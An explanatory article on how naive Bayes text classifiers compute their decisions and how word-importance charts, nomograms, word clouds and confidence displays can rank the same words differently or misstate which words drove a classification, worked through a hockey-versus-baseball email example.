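# Word-Importance Charts and Confidence Displays as Explanations of Bayesian Text Classifiers

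## How a Bayesian text classifier decides and what its explanations display

A Bayesian text classifier sorts texts into categories by weighing the evidence of individual words. In an email program, where the categories are folders, the classifier compares the words of a new message with those of the messages already in each folder and files it in the folder that fits best. Some email programs also explain the choice beside the message with a chart of words, in which *stanley* might stand taller than *game*, and a percentage, such as 98.9% for the Hockey folder. The same short calculation produces both the chart, which accounts for the choice of folder, and the percentage, which gives the classifier's confidence in it.

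The usual form of that calculation is naive Bayes, which combines the sizes of the categories with the probabilities of the words and treats words as independent of one another within each category. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, trace it to 1961, when M. E. Maron devised it to assign subject headings to documents. Language models, the large neural networks behind chatbots, now do much of this classification. Jurafsky and Martin gave naive Bayes a chapter in the August 2024 draft of their textbook but have since moved it to an appendix.

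Naive Bayes remains competitive where people have already labelled many texts and speed or cost matters. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of the method on 10,000 news articles, and it sorted other articles into four topics with 89.1% accuracy. A language model with 27 billion parameters, given no labelled examples, reached 89.0% but took about 13 seconds per article, compared with 0.03 milliseconds for naive Bayes. The language model did better on Amazon product reviews, 97.8% to 88.2%, though its training data may well have included those reviews. Naive Bayes did better on less familiar financial-news texts, 81.7% to 73.0%. A smaller language model trained on the labelled news articles reached 93.3%, so the advantage of naive Bayes is mostly its lower cost. Naive Bayes also needed roughly 10,000 labelled texts to match the larger model on topic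 sorting, more than most people have in their folders.

Junk-mail filtering is probably the most familiar use of Bayesian text classifiers. The filter in the email program Thunderbird uses a Bayes algorithm (Thunderbird, 2024), and the user has to train it. SpamAssassin and Rspamd, two open-source mail filters, also have Bayesian classifiers. Both use a chi-square method to combine the word probabilities, and Rspamd also treats combinations of words as units, so the plain arithmetic below describes them only roughly.

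### The calculation

In an invented example, the owner of an email program has filed 100 messages by hand into two folders, 60 in Hockey and 40 in Baseball. The classifier learns from these training messages. The prior is the probability of a category before the classifier reads a new message. The usual estimate is the category's share of the training messages, here 0.6 for hockey and 0.4 for baseball.

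The word probability, written P(w|c), is how likely the word w is to appear in messages of category c. The classifier estimates it by counting. Suppose the hockey messages contain 4,000 words in total and the baseball messages 3,000, with 1,000 distinct words across both categories. *Stanley* occurs 19 times in the hockey messages, so a plain estimate of its probability there would be 19/4,000. *Pitch* never occurs in the hockey messages, so its plain estimate is zero. Because the classifier multiplies probabilities, that zero would rule out Hockey for any message containing *pitch*, whatever the other words were.

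Smoothing removes the zeros. The common version, add-one or Laplace smoothing, adds one to every count and enlarges the total to match:

P(w|c) = (occurrences of w in c + 1) / (all words in c + number of distinct words)

In hockey, *pitch* now has a probability of 1/5,000, or 0.0002, and *stanley* has a probability of 20/5,000, or 0.004. The classifier assigns no probability to a word that occurs in no training message of either kind, and skips it.

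| Word | Count in hockey | Count in baseball | P(w given hockey) | P(w given baseball) | Ratio | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| game | 249 | 159 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 1.25 | +0.22 |
| stanley | 19 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 8 | +2.08 |
| cup | 29 | 3 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 6 | +1.79 |
| pitch | 0 | 11 | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 1/15 | −2.71 |

Now a message arrives that reads "stanley cup game". The classifier needs the posterior, the probability of each category after reading the message, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

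P(c | message) = P(c) × P(message | c) / P(message)

The denominator is the same for both folders, so it cannot affect which one wins. The independence assumption then lets the classifier replace P(message | c) with a product of word probabilities:

P(c | message) ∝ P(c) × P(w₁|c) × P(w₂|c) × … × P(wₙ|c)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For hockey the product is 0.6 × 0.004 × 0.006 × 0.050, or 0.00000072. For baseball it is 0.4 × 0.0005 × 0.001 × 0.040, or 0.000000008. Dividing each by the sum of the two gives 98.9% for hockey and 1.1% for baseball.

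It is easier to see what each word did by dividing the hockey product by the baseball product. The prior contributes 60/40, or 1.5, and each word contributes the ratio in the table:

1.5 × 8 × 6 × 1.25 = 90

The odds are 90 to 1 in favour of hockey, and 90/91 is the same 98.9%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is the log-odds form of Bayes' rule:

log [P(hockey | message) / P(baseball | message)] = log [P(hockey) / P(baseball)] + Σ log [P(w|hockey) / P(w|baseball)]

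Each word in the message adds a weight of evidence to the sum. This weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's probabilities in the two categories. A positive weight favours hockey and a negative weight favours baseball. In natural logarithms, the sum for the example is 0.41 + 2.08 + 1.79 + 0.22 = 4.50, which is the logarithm of 90. If the message had also contained *pitch*, that word's weight of −2.71 would have reduced the total to 1.79, or odds of 6 to 1, and the display would have shown 85.7%.

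Programs work in logarithms because a product of several hundred small probabilities is too small for a computer to store accurately. Logarithms also make the result easier to chart. A word's weight stays the same whatever other words the message contains, so each word can have its own bar, and the bars plus the prior add up exactly to the model's result. Stanford's January 2025 lecture slides, *Text Classification and Naive Bayes*, give as one reason to teach the method that a student can do the computation by hand and see which factors played a part, which is much harder with a huge neural network.

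That simplicity depends on the independence assumption, which is false in the example. In hockey mail, *stanley* and *cup* tend to appear together, yet the classifier multiplies 8 by 6 as if the two words were independent evidence. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2009), in *Text classification and Naive Bayes*, make the same point with *hong* and *kong*, and conclude that naive Bayes often picks the right category but estimates its probability badly.

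With more than two folders, the classifier can still compute the product separately for each folder. But a weight of evidence always compares two categories, so a designer who wants to chart weights has to choose which two folders to compare.

### Two models under one name

The calculation above uses the multinomial model, which includes only the words present in the message and counts repetitions. If *cup* appeared twice, its factor of 6 would enter twice and the odds would rise to 540 to 1. The other common version, the Bernoulli model, ignores repetitions but includes every word in the vocabulary, present or absent. A word's probability in this model is the share of a category's messages that contain it at least once. For each word missing from the new message, the model multiplies by one minus that word's probability.

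Suppose the 11 occurrences of *pitch* fall in 11 different baseball messages. Bernoulli smoothing adds one to the count of messages containing the word and two to the number of messages in each class, so the probability that a message contains *pitch* is 12/42 in baseball and 1/62 in hockey. The absence of *pitch* then favors hockey by a factor of (61/62)/(30/42), or about 1.38. This absence evidence is stronger than the factor of 1.25 from the presence of *game* under the multinomial model.

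The two models can disagree about the same message. Manning and colleagues train both on four tiny documents, three about China and one not, and then test them on a document consisting of *Chinese* three times, *Tokyo* and *Japan*. The multinomial model classifies it as China, with a probability of about 69%, while the Bernoulli model classifies it as not-China, with a probability of about 81%. They disagree mostly because the Bernoulli model ignores the repetitions of *Chinese*. It also treats the absence of *Beijing*, *Shanghai* and *Macao* as slight evidence against China.

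The multinomial and Bernoulli models are both called naive Bayes. To clear up the resulting confusion, McCallum and Nigam (1998) compared them on five collections of web pages, newsgroup posts and news stories in *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification*. The multinomial model made 27% fewer errors on average. On the newsgroup posts, it reached 85% accuracy, compared with 74% for the Bernoulli model. The Bernoulli model did well with small vocabularies. On a set of university web pages, it reached 87% accuracy using 100 words, while the multinomial model reached 86% using 5,000.

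Under the multinomial model, a list of the words in a message, together with the prior, accounts for the classifier's whole calculation. Under the Bernoulli model, the same list leaves out every absent word, and absent words usually far outnumber those present. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes an email prototype that used both the presence and absence of words, with a vocabulary of about 6,000. A message containing 100 of those words would leave some 5,900 absences in the calculation. Earlier work by the same group had found that people readily understood how a word's presence affected the filing of a message but struggled with the idea that its absence could. The group's later prototype, EluciDebug, described in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett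 and colleagues, 2015), uses the multinomial model.

### The displays and the questions users bring to them

Interfaces for these classifiers use two kinds of display. An importance chart shows how much each word matters, using the height or position of a bar or the size of the word in a word cloud. A confidence display shows the posterior as a number, a pie chart or a pointer. Most interfaces combine the two. The 2011 prototype had a bar for each word and an arrow that swung towards one of two folders according to the difference between their posteriors. EluciDebug pairs a word cloud with a column of percentages.

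Most importance charts in this field are bar charts, though people often call them histograms. They have a separate bar for each word, such as *stanley*, *cup* or *game*. In statistics, a histogram divides the range of a numerical quantity into intervals and shows how many observations fall in each, such as how many messages are between 0 and 50 words long, between 50 and 100, and so on. In a bar chart, the designer chooses the order of the bars and the scale of the axis, and a bar's height need not be a count.

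A user may look at such a display to learn what the model computed, to find out which words the decision depended on, or to judge whether the decision is right. The answers to these three questions can differ even for a three-word message.

For "stanley cup game", the model adds 0.41, 2.08, 1.79 and 0.22. A chart of the three word weights and the prior shows this computation in full.

A decision depended on a word if removing the word would have changed the decision. Removing *stanley* from the message lowers the odds from 90:1 to 11.25:1 and the posterior to 91.8%, so the message still goes to Hockey. The decision therefore did not depend on *stanley*, even though it has the largest weight of the three words. The chart is correct in this case, but a user can't conclude from the tallest bar that its word decided the classification.

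Whether the decision is right depends on the message and on what its owner wants. If a colleague named Stanley wrote the message about a cup game in the local baseball league, the folder is wrong even though every number in the calculation is still correct.

Designers have not always separated these questions. For the 2011 prototype, Kulesza and colleagues generated candidate questions from a small grammar, discarded those that made no sense for an email sorter and kept nine for the menu. Users could ask why a message would go to one folder, why it would not go to another, why a given word mattered to a folder, or why they could not get a message to go where they wanted. All nine questions concern the classifier's behaviour, the display or the effect of the user's changes, not whether the filing is correct. Four years later, the EluciDebug team held that a complete explanation should include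 "how likely it is that each prediction is correct", and they met this requirement by showing the classifier's confidence. That works only if the classifier is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 99 in 100 of the messages it files with 99% confidence belong where it puts them.

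## What the bars measure in different displays

Some word-importance charts plot the weight of evidence. Others plot how common a word is in a folder, how far the word alone moves the folder's probability, or how well it separates the folders across a whole collection. These quantities can rank the same words in opposite orders, so readers need to know which one a chart plots to interpret the height of its bars.

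### Weight of evidence and information gain

The log-ratio from the hockey example was in use among wartime codebreakers. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, credits Alan Turing with applying the underlying ratio to codebreaking in 1941. Turing called it the factor in favour of a hypothesis, and statisticians now call it the Bayes factor:

factor in favour of H = P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

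where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence. The weight of evidence is its logarithm.

Good derives this measure from a few requirements. The weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The final probability should depend only on the weight and the initial probability. These requirements make the weight a function of the ratio above. If the weights of separate pieces of evidence must also add up, like weights in a pair of scales, the function has to be a logarithm, and only the unit can be chosen freely.

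Turing measured weight of evidence in bans, using logarithms to base 10. A deciban is a tenth of a ban and multiplies the odds by about 5/4. I. J. Good thought this was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive. In "stanley cup game", the word *game* has a factor of 1.25, so it contributes about one deciban. *Stanley* contributes nine and *cup* nearly eight.

Around 1990 the computer scientist Igor Kononenko proposed explaining naive Bayes with a different quantity, the information gained about a category from one piece of evidence:

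information gain = log₂ P(c|w) − log₂ P(c)

Here P(c|w) is the probability of the category when w is the only word read. *Stanley* alone raises the probability of hockey from 0.6 to 0.923, a gain of 0.62 bits. *Cup* gains 0.58 bits and *game* 0.12. The gains rank the words in the same order as the weights of evidence do, but with different spacing. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no word can gain more than 0.74 bits for hockey, and the gains of strong words are close together below that limit.

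The gains also change with the sizes of the folders. If Hockey held 90% of the training messages and people used words as before, the gain from *stanley* would fall from 0.62 bits to 0.13, but its weight of evidence would still be 2.08. Good objected to this kind of measure when philosophers proposed P(H|E)/P(H) as a degree of confirmation, because neither that ratio nor its logarithm is a function of the weight of evidence.

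Adding up the gains takes extra work too. Adding the three gains to hockey's prior of 0.6 gives 1.505, which is impossible as a probability. The reader has to do the same sum for baseball, which gives 0.0167, then divide hockey's figure by the total of the two to recover the 98.9%. *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*, by Možina, Demšar and colleagues, describes this as the main disadvantage of an earlier chart that plotted Kononenko's contributions.

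### Pies, rulers and stacked bars

The Evidence Visualizer, part of a 1990s data-mining product called MineSet, had two ways of drawing evidence. Becker, Kohavi and colleagues, in *Method, system, and computer program product for visualizing an evidence classifier*, describe it in a patent. They designed it for tables of records, such as mushrooms with a recorded odour and cap colour. Each attribute has a row of pie charts, one for each value, and each pie has a slice for every category:

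slice for c = P(w|c) / (sum of P(w|k) over all categories k)

In the pies for words, the hockey slice is 89% for *stanley*, 86% for *cup* and 56% for *game*. The pies are three-dimensional, and a pie's height shows how many training records have that attribute value, so the user can see how much data the slices are based on.

When the user selects a category, bars replace the pies. The height of a bar is the "evidence for" that category:

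evidence for c = −log(1 − slice for c)

In natural logarithms, this gives *stanley* 2.20, *cup* 1.95 and *game* 0.81. The bar for *game* is now more than a third as tall as the bar for *stanley*, although its weight of evidence is only about a tenth as large. A word that is equally common in both folders has a slice of 50% and still gets a bar of 0.69, so part of the height of every hockey word's bar does not help separate the folders.

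A menu option removes it by subtracting, for each value, the smallest evidence that the value gives to any category. With two categories, the remainder is exactly the weight of evidence for the favoured category: 2.20 − 0.12 = 2.08 for *stanley* and 0.81 − 0.59 = 0.22 for *game*. With three or more categories, the two no longer match, because 1 minus the slice combines all the other categories.

Becker and colleagues use "importance" differently, for a score from 0 to 100 that measures how well an attribute predicts the category overall. Odour scores 92 in the mushroom data, and every other attribute scores below 48. Veil colour adds little evidence in most cases because nearly all the mushrooms have white veils, and white is about equally common among edible and poisonous ones. But a yellow veil is strong evidence that a mushroom is poisonous. In email, a word found in only three messages,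 all about hockey, would likewise score low overall but would strongly affect the classification of a fourth message that contained it.

Možina and colleagues preferred the nomogram, a printed chart of parallel rulers that lets a reader do a calculation by eye. In their 2004 version, each attribute has a ruler and each value has a mark on it. The position of the mark is the logarithm of an odds ratio:

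log { [P(c|a) / P(not c|a)] / [P(c) / P(not c)] } = log [P(a|c) / P(a|not c)]

where a is the value of the attribute. The right-hand side is the weight of evidence. Zero on each ruler means no change from the prior, and marks to the right raise the probability of the chosen category.

Možina and colleagues use a nomogram to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Of the 2,201 people aboard, 32.3% survived. Being female has the largest log odds ratio, 1.744, which they rescale to 100 points. Being a child adds slightly less than 50 points and raises the probability of survival to about 52%. Travelling first class adds about 70 more, and a scale at the bottom of the nomogram converts the total of 120 into a probability of about 80%. On a nomogram for the four hockey and baseball words, *pitch* would be at −100 points, *stanley* at 77, *cup* at 66 and *game* at 8.

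The nomogram can also show a confidence interval around each mark, which matters for rare words. The weight of *stanley* is estimated from 19 occurrences in hockey and one in baseball. If that one occurrence had been some other word, the smoothed ratio would have been 16 instead of 8, and the weight 2.77 instead of 2.08. One fewer *game* in the baseball messages would change that word's weight by less than 0.01. A plain bar chart doesn't show that the weight of *stanley* is less certain than the weight of *game*.

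Možina and colleagues argue that people compare positions along a line more easily than pie slices, citing Edward Tufte's work on statistical graphics. They concede that a nomogram shows only one category at a time, whereas the pies show them all.

ExplainD, which Poulin and colleagues published in 2006, uses stacked bars to show positive and negative evidence. Di Nunzio and Sordoni (2012), in *Picturing Bayesians Classifiers*, describe it as a framework for any classifier that adds up evidence, including naive Bayes and logistic regression. Its five levels of explanation cover the decision, the evidence for it, speculation about other decisions, a ranking of the evidence and the source of the evidence. The area of each word's segment represents that word's contribution. For the message "stanley cup game pitch", the positive stack would total 4.50, including the prior, and the negative stack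 2.71. The difference, 1.79, is the classifier's result in log-odds.

### The same message drawn two ways

In the 2011 email prototype, the bars are all the same length and slide up and down between two extremes, Required at the top and Forbidden at the bottom. Each bar's position shows P(w|c), the probability that a message in the folder contains the word. Kulesza and colleagues call this probability the word's weight, but unlike a weight of evidence, it refers to only one folder.

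That difference can reverse the order of the bars in a chart. Suppose a designer charts the words in "stanley cup game" by P(w|hockey), using the probabilities from the earlier calculation. *Game* has the tallest bar, at 0.050, followed by *cup* at 0.006 and *stanley* at 0.004, so the bar for *game* is 12.5 times as tall as the bar for *stanley*. If the designer charts the weights of evidence instead, *stanley* comes first at 2.08, *cup* second at 1.79 and *game* last at 0.22.

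Both charts are accurate. *Game* accounts for 5% of the words in hockey messages, more than either of the other two words. But it also accounts for 4% of the words in baseball messages, so it barely helps the classifier choose between the folders. *Stanley* is rare in both, but it is eight times as common in hockey messages as in baseball messages, so it is stronger evidence for hockey.

The first chart shows which of these words are common in the Hockey folder, and the second shows why the classifier chose Hockey over Baseball. The user also needs the total to tell whether the decision depended on *stanley*. Neither chart can show whether Hockey is the right folder.

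When a user asked why a message would be filed to a given folder, the prototype showed the one-folder chart. It showed two folders side by side only when the user asked why the message would *not* go to the other one. Kulesza and colleagues describe a user who asks the second question about a message that the program has wrongly assigned to Resumes instead of Systems. The bars for *please* are equally high for both folders, so the word doesn't affect the choice between them. In the one-folder chart for Resumes, the bar for *please* would have looked the same as the bar for a useful word with the same probability.

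The prototype left out stop words (very common words such as *a* and *the*), which would otherwise have had some of the highest bars in every folder. This removes the worst cases but leaves *game*, which is common in both folders but is not a stop word.

The labels on the scale cause a separate problem, because any word that appears in fewer than half of a folder's messages falls on the Forbidden side, however strongly it points to that folder. Suppose the 19 occurrences of *stanley* in hockey fall in 19 different messages. Under the Bernoulli model, which the prototype used, the smoothed probability that a hockey message contains the word is 20/62, or 0.32. For baseball it is 2/42, or 0.05. The presence of *stanley* therefore multiplies the odds of hockey by 6.8, yet its bar sits below the middle of the scale.

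EluciDebug dropped the Required and Forbidden labels and always shows two bars for each word, blue for hockey and green for baseball. Kulesza and colleagues give the examples of *canadian*, whose blue bar is about twice as high as its green one, and *player*, whose bars are about equal. The reader has to judge the ratio between the bars, but the gap between them is easier to see. On an ordinary scale, the gap would be 0.010 for *game* and 0.0035 for *stanley*, so *game* would have the wider gap even though it is weaker evidence.

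EluciDebug's word cloud does the division for the reader. It bases the size of each word on this ratio:

P(w|c₁)^f / P(w|c₂)^f

where c₁ is the folder in which the word is more probable and f is the number of times the word occurs in the message. The colour of the word indicates c₁. For the example message the ratios are 8 for *stanley*, 6 for *cup* and 1.25 for *game*, the same order as the weights of evidence. If *cup* appeared twice, its ratio would be 36 and it would become the largest word in the cloud. The ratios combine by multiplication, so a reader cannot add up the sizes to get the result.

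The same screen can therefore show *game* as the smallest word in the cloud and give it the tallest pair of bars in the chart. Users can also change the classifier by dragging a bar, but they can only read the cloud.

The table gives the value that each display would assign to the three words, with hockey as the chosen category.

| Quantity | Where it appears | stanley | cup | game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
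| Weight of evidence (natural logarithm) | ExplainD's stacked bars | 2.08 | 1.79 | 0.22 |
| Weight of evidence, rescaled to 100 points | Nomogram | 77 | 66 | 8 |
| Information gain, in bits | Kononenko's explanation | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Normalised probability | Evidence Visualizer's pies | 89% | 86% | 56% |
| −log(1 − normalised probability) | Evidence Visualizer's bars | 2.20 | 1.95 | 0.81 |
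| Ratio of word probabilities | EluciDebug's word cloud | 8 | 6 | 1.25 |
| P(w given hockey) | 2011 prototype; blue bars in EluciDebug | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.050 |

The 2011 prototype would have used the share of messages containing each word, not the share of all words given here.

Even specialists can mix up these quantities. Možina and colleagues give the formula for the Evidence Visualizer's bars as −log(1 − P(a|c)), using the plain conditional probability where Becker and colleagues specify the pie slice. For the example message, that formula would give *game* a bar of 0.051 and *stanley* a bar of 0.004, which reverses their order.

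### Which evidence gets a bar

After choosing a quantity, a designer still has to decide which evidence to draw. The Evidence Visualizer and the nomogram show the whole model, with every value of every attribute, and the user picks the values that apply to a given case. Di Nunzio and Sordoni list Becker's requirements for such displays. Users should be able to see the whole model and not just one case, compare the evidence from every value, and judge how much data supports each probability. The display should also remain understandable when there are many attributes.

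The Titanic nomogram has three rulers, but an email classifier with a ruler for every word would need thousands, most of them irrelevant to the message on the screen. In a chart of the whole example model, the longest bar is for *pitch*, at −2.71, even though the message "stanley cup game" does not contain that word. A chart of the message alone leaves out irrelevant words but doesn't show how the classifier would treat them in other messages. EluciDebug provides both views, with a word cloud for the selected message and a bar chart of all the words the classifier uses.

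Under the Bernoulli model, a chart of one message also has to deal with the words the message doesn't contain. Kulesza and colleagues argued in 2011 that leaving out absent words makes an explanation easier to understand but obscures part of the classifier's logic. Their sliding bars cover both present and absent words, since a bar's distance from the top of its range is the probability that the word is absent. The drawback was that the display included all of the roughly 6,000 words in the collection.

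There is a more compact way to account for absent words. Di Nunzio and Sordoni write the Bernoulli calculation for one category as two sums:

log P(message|c) = Σ xₖ log [θₖ / (1 − θₖ)] + Σ log(1 − θₖ)

where θₖ is the probability that a message in category c contains word k, and xₖ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The first sum includes only the words in the message. The second covers the whole vocabulary but is the same for every message, so a program can compute it in advance.

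They present this as a way to speed up the calculation, but it would also simplify a chart. A designer could draw one fixed bar for a message with no words, and then one bar for each word that is present. In the earlier Bernoulli example, the presence of *pitch* has a weight of −2.87 and its absence a weight of +0.32. In the compact chart, the fixed bar would include the +0.32 for every message, and the bar for *pitch*, when present, would be −3.19. The totals are the same in both charts, but the bar for the same word would have a different length in each.

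Many charts save space by showing only the strongest words. The multinomial model does not count absent words, but a long message can still contain more words than fit on a screen. Suppose the ten strongest words in a message each favour Hockey by 0.8, for a total of 8, while forty weaker words each favour Baseball by 0.25, for a total of 10. A chart of the top ten words would show only evidence for Hockey, but the classifier would file the message under Baseball, even after adding 0.41 for Hockey's larger prior.

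An extra bar labelled "other evidence", at −10, would make that chart add up. The user would see that the classifier had also used words not shown in the chart. But the bar would look the same if the hidden words contributed +5 and −15, so the user could not tell which of them to question.

The chart also needs to show the prior. The 2011 prototype showed the number of messages beside each folder name but gave the prior no bar, because all the folders started with the same number of training messages. Equal priors have a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the omission was harmless. In the hockey example, however, the prior contributes 0.41, almost twice as much as *game*.

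The prior matters more when the evidence is weaker. *L2 Naïve Bayes Classifier* (Ridgeway, 2025) teaches the evidence balance sheet, which lists the evidence for and against a prediction in two columns and gives the prior its own row. One example estimates whether a person on parole in Georgia will be arrested again within three years. The weights are multiplied by 100 for readability. The positive column contains 31 for the prior, 28 for a property offence and 11 for the length of the prison term. The negative column totals −127, mostly from education and gender. The sum is −57, which corresponds to a probability of 36%. Without the row for the prior, the visible weights would add up to −88 and correspond to a probability of 29%.

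Other displays put the prior elsewhere. A nomogram builds it into the scale that converts points to probabilities. The Evidence Visualizer shows it in a separate pie chart, which changes to the posterior as the user selects values. EluciDebug shows it as a bar chart of folder sizes below the word cloud, followed by the resulting confidence. All three include the prior, but only the balance sheet shows it in the same units as the other evidence, so a reader can see at once whether it outweighs a particular item.

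### Soundness, completeness and a ten-word model

Kulesza and colleagues described the conflict behind these choices in their 2015 work on EluciDebug. An explanation is sound if what it conveys about the classifier is true, and complete if it covers everything the classifier uses. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree makes the explanation less sound because it describes a different model, while showing only the ten most informative of a model's 10,000 features makes it less complete. Their third principle, "But Don't Overwhelm", conflicts with the other two because people stop reading an explanation that takes too much effort.

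Soundness is fairly easy to achieve for naive Bayes, but it is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. A chart of P(w|hockey) is sound because every bar accurately shows a probability in the model. It is incomplete because it omits the probabilities for baseball, which the classifier also used. A designer who checked each bar against the model's numbers would find no error in a chart that puts *game* first.

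To make EluciDebug complete, Kulesza and colleagues worked from Brian Lim and Anind Dey's list of explanation types. The word cloud and folder sizes explain why the classifier made a prediction and how it combined the evidence. The bar chart lists all the inputs the classifier can use, and the column of percentages shows how certain the classifier is. Another panel counts the messages that contain a word as the user types it, to show what might happen if the classifier took that word into account.

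Kulesza and colleagues made EluciDebug's model small enough to show in full on a bar chart. Its classifier starts with only ten words and ignores the rest, so ten pairs of bars cover every word that can affect a prediction. Users can then add or remove words. A chart of several thousand words would have overwhelmed people, and users of the earlier prototype had struggled to work out which words to adjust. Showing only the top ten words of a model that large would have left out most of it.

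The program selects the ten words by information gain. Here the term means how much knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about the folder, averaged over all the training messages, which is different from Kononenko's measure. Like the importance score for mushroom odour, this average measures a word's general usefulness, not its effect on one message.

The smaller model seemed no less accurate than larger ones. Kulesza and colleagues had decided that 50 words was the most a user should have to see, and they tested models of up to that size. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of messages assigned to a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the classifier finds. The score did not improve between 10 and 50 words.

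The test did not cover models that use every word, which scored considerably higher once people had labelled many messages. In the experiment that followed, participants working without explanations labelled 182 messages on average. Classifiers trained on those messages scored 0.77 with the ten best words and 0.94 with all of them, so a ten-word chart could have fully described only the lower-scoring classifier.

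## When an accurate bar misidentifies the words behind a decision

A chart can report all of a classifier's weights exactly and still mislead readers about which words produced a decision. Each bar describes one word on its own, but the decision depends on the total. A word's effect also depends on what the message would have contained in its place and on how much of its evidence other words repeat.

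### Words the decision did not need

Deleting *stanley*, the strongest word in "stanley cup game", doesn't change the classification from Hockey. Deleting only *cup* leaves odds of 15 to 1 for Hockey, and deleting only *game* leaves 72 to 1. Deleting all three words leaves the prior odds of 1.5 to 1, so the classifier puts even an empty message in Hockey. The charted words raised the posterior probability of Hockey from 60% to 98.9% but didn't change the decision.

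Deleting one word at a time can also hide words that matter jointly. Suppose the folder sizes were reversed, with 40 hockey messages and 60 baseball messages, and the word probabilities stayed the same. The odds for Hockey would be 40 to 1. They would be 5 to 1 without *stanley* and about 6.7 to 1 without *cup*, so neither word would seem to matter. Without both, the odds would fall to 0.83 to 1 and the message would go to Baseball, so the Hockey decision depends on at least one of the two words being present.

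A reader who can see the total can check a single word by comparing its bar with that total. Deleting a word that favours Hockey changes the decision only if the word's weight is greater than the total. For "stanley cup game" the total is 4.50, more than twice the 2.08 weight of *stanley*, so deleting *stanley* would not change the decision. Adding *pitch* to the message reduces the total to 1.79. Deleting *stanley* would then change the decision, because the odds for Hockey would fall to 0.75 to 1. The bar for *stanley* is the same height in both charts.

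### Removing a word and marking it absent

Under the multinomial model, an absent word contributes nothing, so deleting a word from the message has the same effect as making the classifier ignore it. Deleting and ignoring a word can have different effects in a model that treats a word's absence as evidence.

Poulin and colleagues found such a disagreement when they used ExplainD on a naive Bayes classifier that labels proteins using terms such as *transmembrane* and *inner membrane*. For one protein, *transmembrane* ranked only thirteenth in the evidence, so a chart of the ten strongest terms would have left it out. Yet the decision reversed when they marked the term absent, though not when the classifier ignored it.

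For example, the term *inner membrane* contributes +5.44 when it is present and −1.77 when it is absent. Ignoring the term when it is present lowers the total by 5.44, while marking it absent lowers the total by 7.21, because the classifier loses the positive evidence and gains negative evidence. If the total lies between 5.44 and 7.21, only marking the term absent reverses the decision. A bar that shows 5.44 is accurate, but it understates how far the total would fall if the protein lacked the term.

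Each test answers a question a user might ask. Marking a word absent answers "Would this message have gone to Hockey if the sender had not written *stanley*?" Ignoring the word answers "Would it have gone there if the classifier did not use *stanley* at all?", and the weight of evidence answers this second question. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023) give the algebra in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*. One way to remove a variable from a classifier is to average the classifier's predictions over all the values the variable could take. For naive Bayes, this average equals the result of dropping the variable's factor, so the change in log-odds is the variable's weight of evidence.

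### Two bars for one piece of evidence

Suppose that *cup* tells the reader nothing more about the folder once *stanley* is known, because in this mail the two words belong to the same phrase. The factor of 6 for *cup* should then drop out, leaving odds of

1.5 × 8 × 1.25 = 15

or 93.8% for Hockey instead of 98.9%. The chart still shows bars of 2.08 and 1.79. Both are correct reports of what the classifier added up, and each correctly describes how its own word divides between the two folders. But a reader who takes them for two independent clues is counting one clue twice, as the classifier did.

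Double counting can change the label as well as the confidence. In *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers*, Rennie, Shih and colleagues (2003) imagine sorting documents about Boston from documents about San Francisco. *Boston* is as common in the first group as *San Francisco* is in the second, and *san* and *francisco* rarely appear apart. Each mention of San Francisco then adds two units of evidence, while each mention of Boston adds one. A document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times gets five units for Boston and six for San Francisco, so the classifier labels it San Francisco.

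On a chart that multiplies each weight by the number of occurrences, *boston* would have a bar of 5 and *san* and *francisco* would each have a bar of 3, so the tallest bar would favour the losing category. A reader might conclude that many small clues had outweighed a large one, when the document names Boston more often than San Francisco.

The same fault appears in real collections. Rennie and colleagues trained a classifier to find news stories about barley, and it favoured the barley category so strongly that it worked best when that category started with a much lower score. In their most extreme case, the best starting score for barley was −94.6, compared with −5.43 based on the share of barley stories in the training set. They think the independence assumption is the likely cause.

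Repetitions of a word are also dependent evidence. A writer who has used a word once is likely to use it again, but the multinomial model treats every occurrence as new evidence. For an average word in one set of documents, the model's probability of nine occurrences was about 10^−21, while the observed rate was about 10^−4. Rennie and colleagues replaced the count f with log₂(1 + f), which leaves a count of one unchanged. With that correction, a second *cup* in the hockey message would raise the odds from 90 to 1 to about 257 to 1, instead of 540 to 1.

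They also divided each category's weights by the sum of their absolute values, so that a category full of stock phrases would not dominate. This change and a correction for unequal amounts of training data together raised accuracy from 58.2% to 88.9% on a collection of documents sorted by industry. On newsgroup posts, where every category had about the same amount of training data, accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 85.7%. Most of the larger gain therefore probably came from the correction for unequal training data, and the experiment does not show how many errors double counting causes by itself.

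### The same evidence in different models

Naive Bayes classifies a text by adding up weights. Rennie and colleagues point out that its decision rule has the same form as those of logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, a method that looks for the widest gap between two categories. But naive Bayes estimates each word's weight separately, while the other two methods fit all the weights together, so a word that repeats another's evidence can get a smaller weight.

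Možina and colleagues compared naive Bayes with logistic regression on the Titanic data by drawing a nomogram for each. The two charts were nearly identical except for one value, *crew*. All the crew were adults and most were men, so *crew* repeats much of what sex and age already convey.

In their table of passengers, 32% of all the people aboard survived, compared with 24% of the crew and 21% of the men. Naive Bayes adds a weight of −0.42 for *crew*, −0.57 for *male* and a small weight for *adult*, which gives an adult man in the crew a survival probability of about 14%. That is well below the 24% for the crew as a whole, although most of the crew were adult men. The bar for *crew* correctly shows that crew members survived less often than other people aboard, but not that working on the ship lowered a man's chances.

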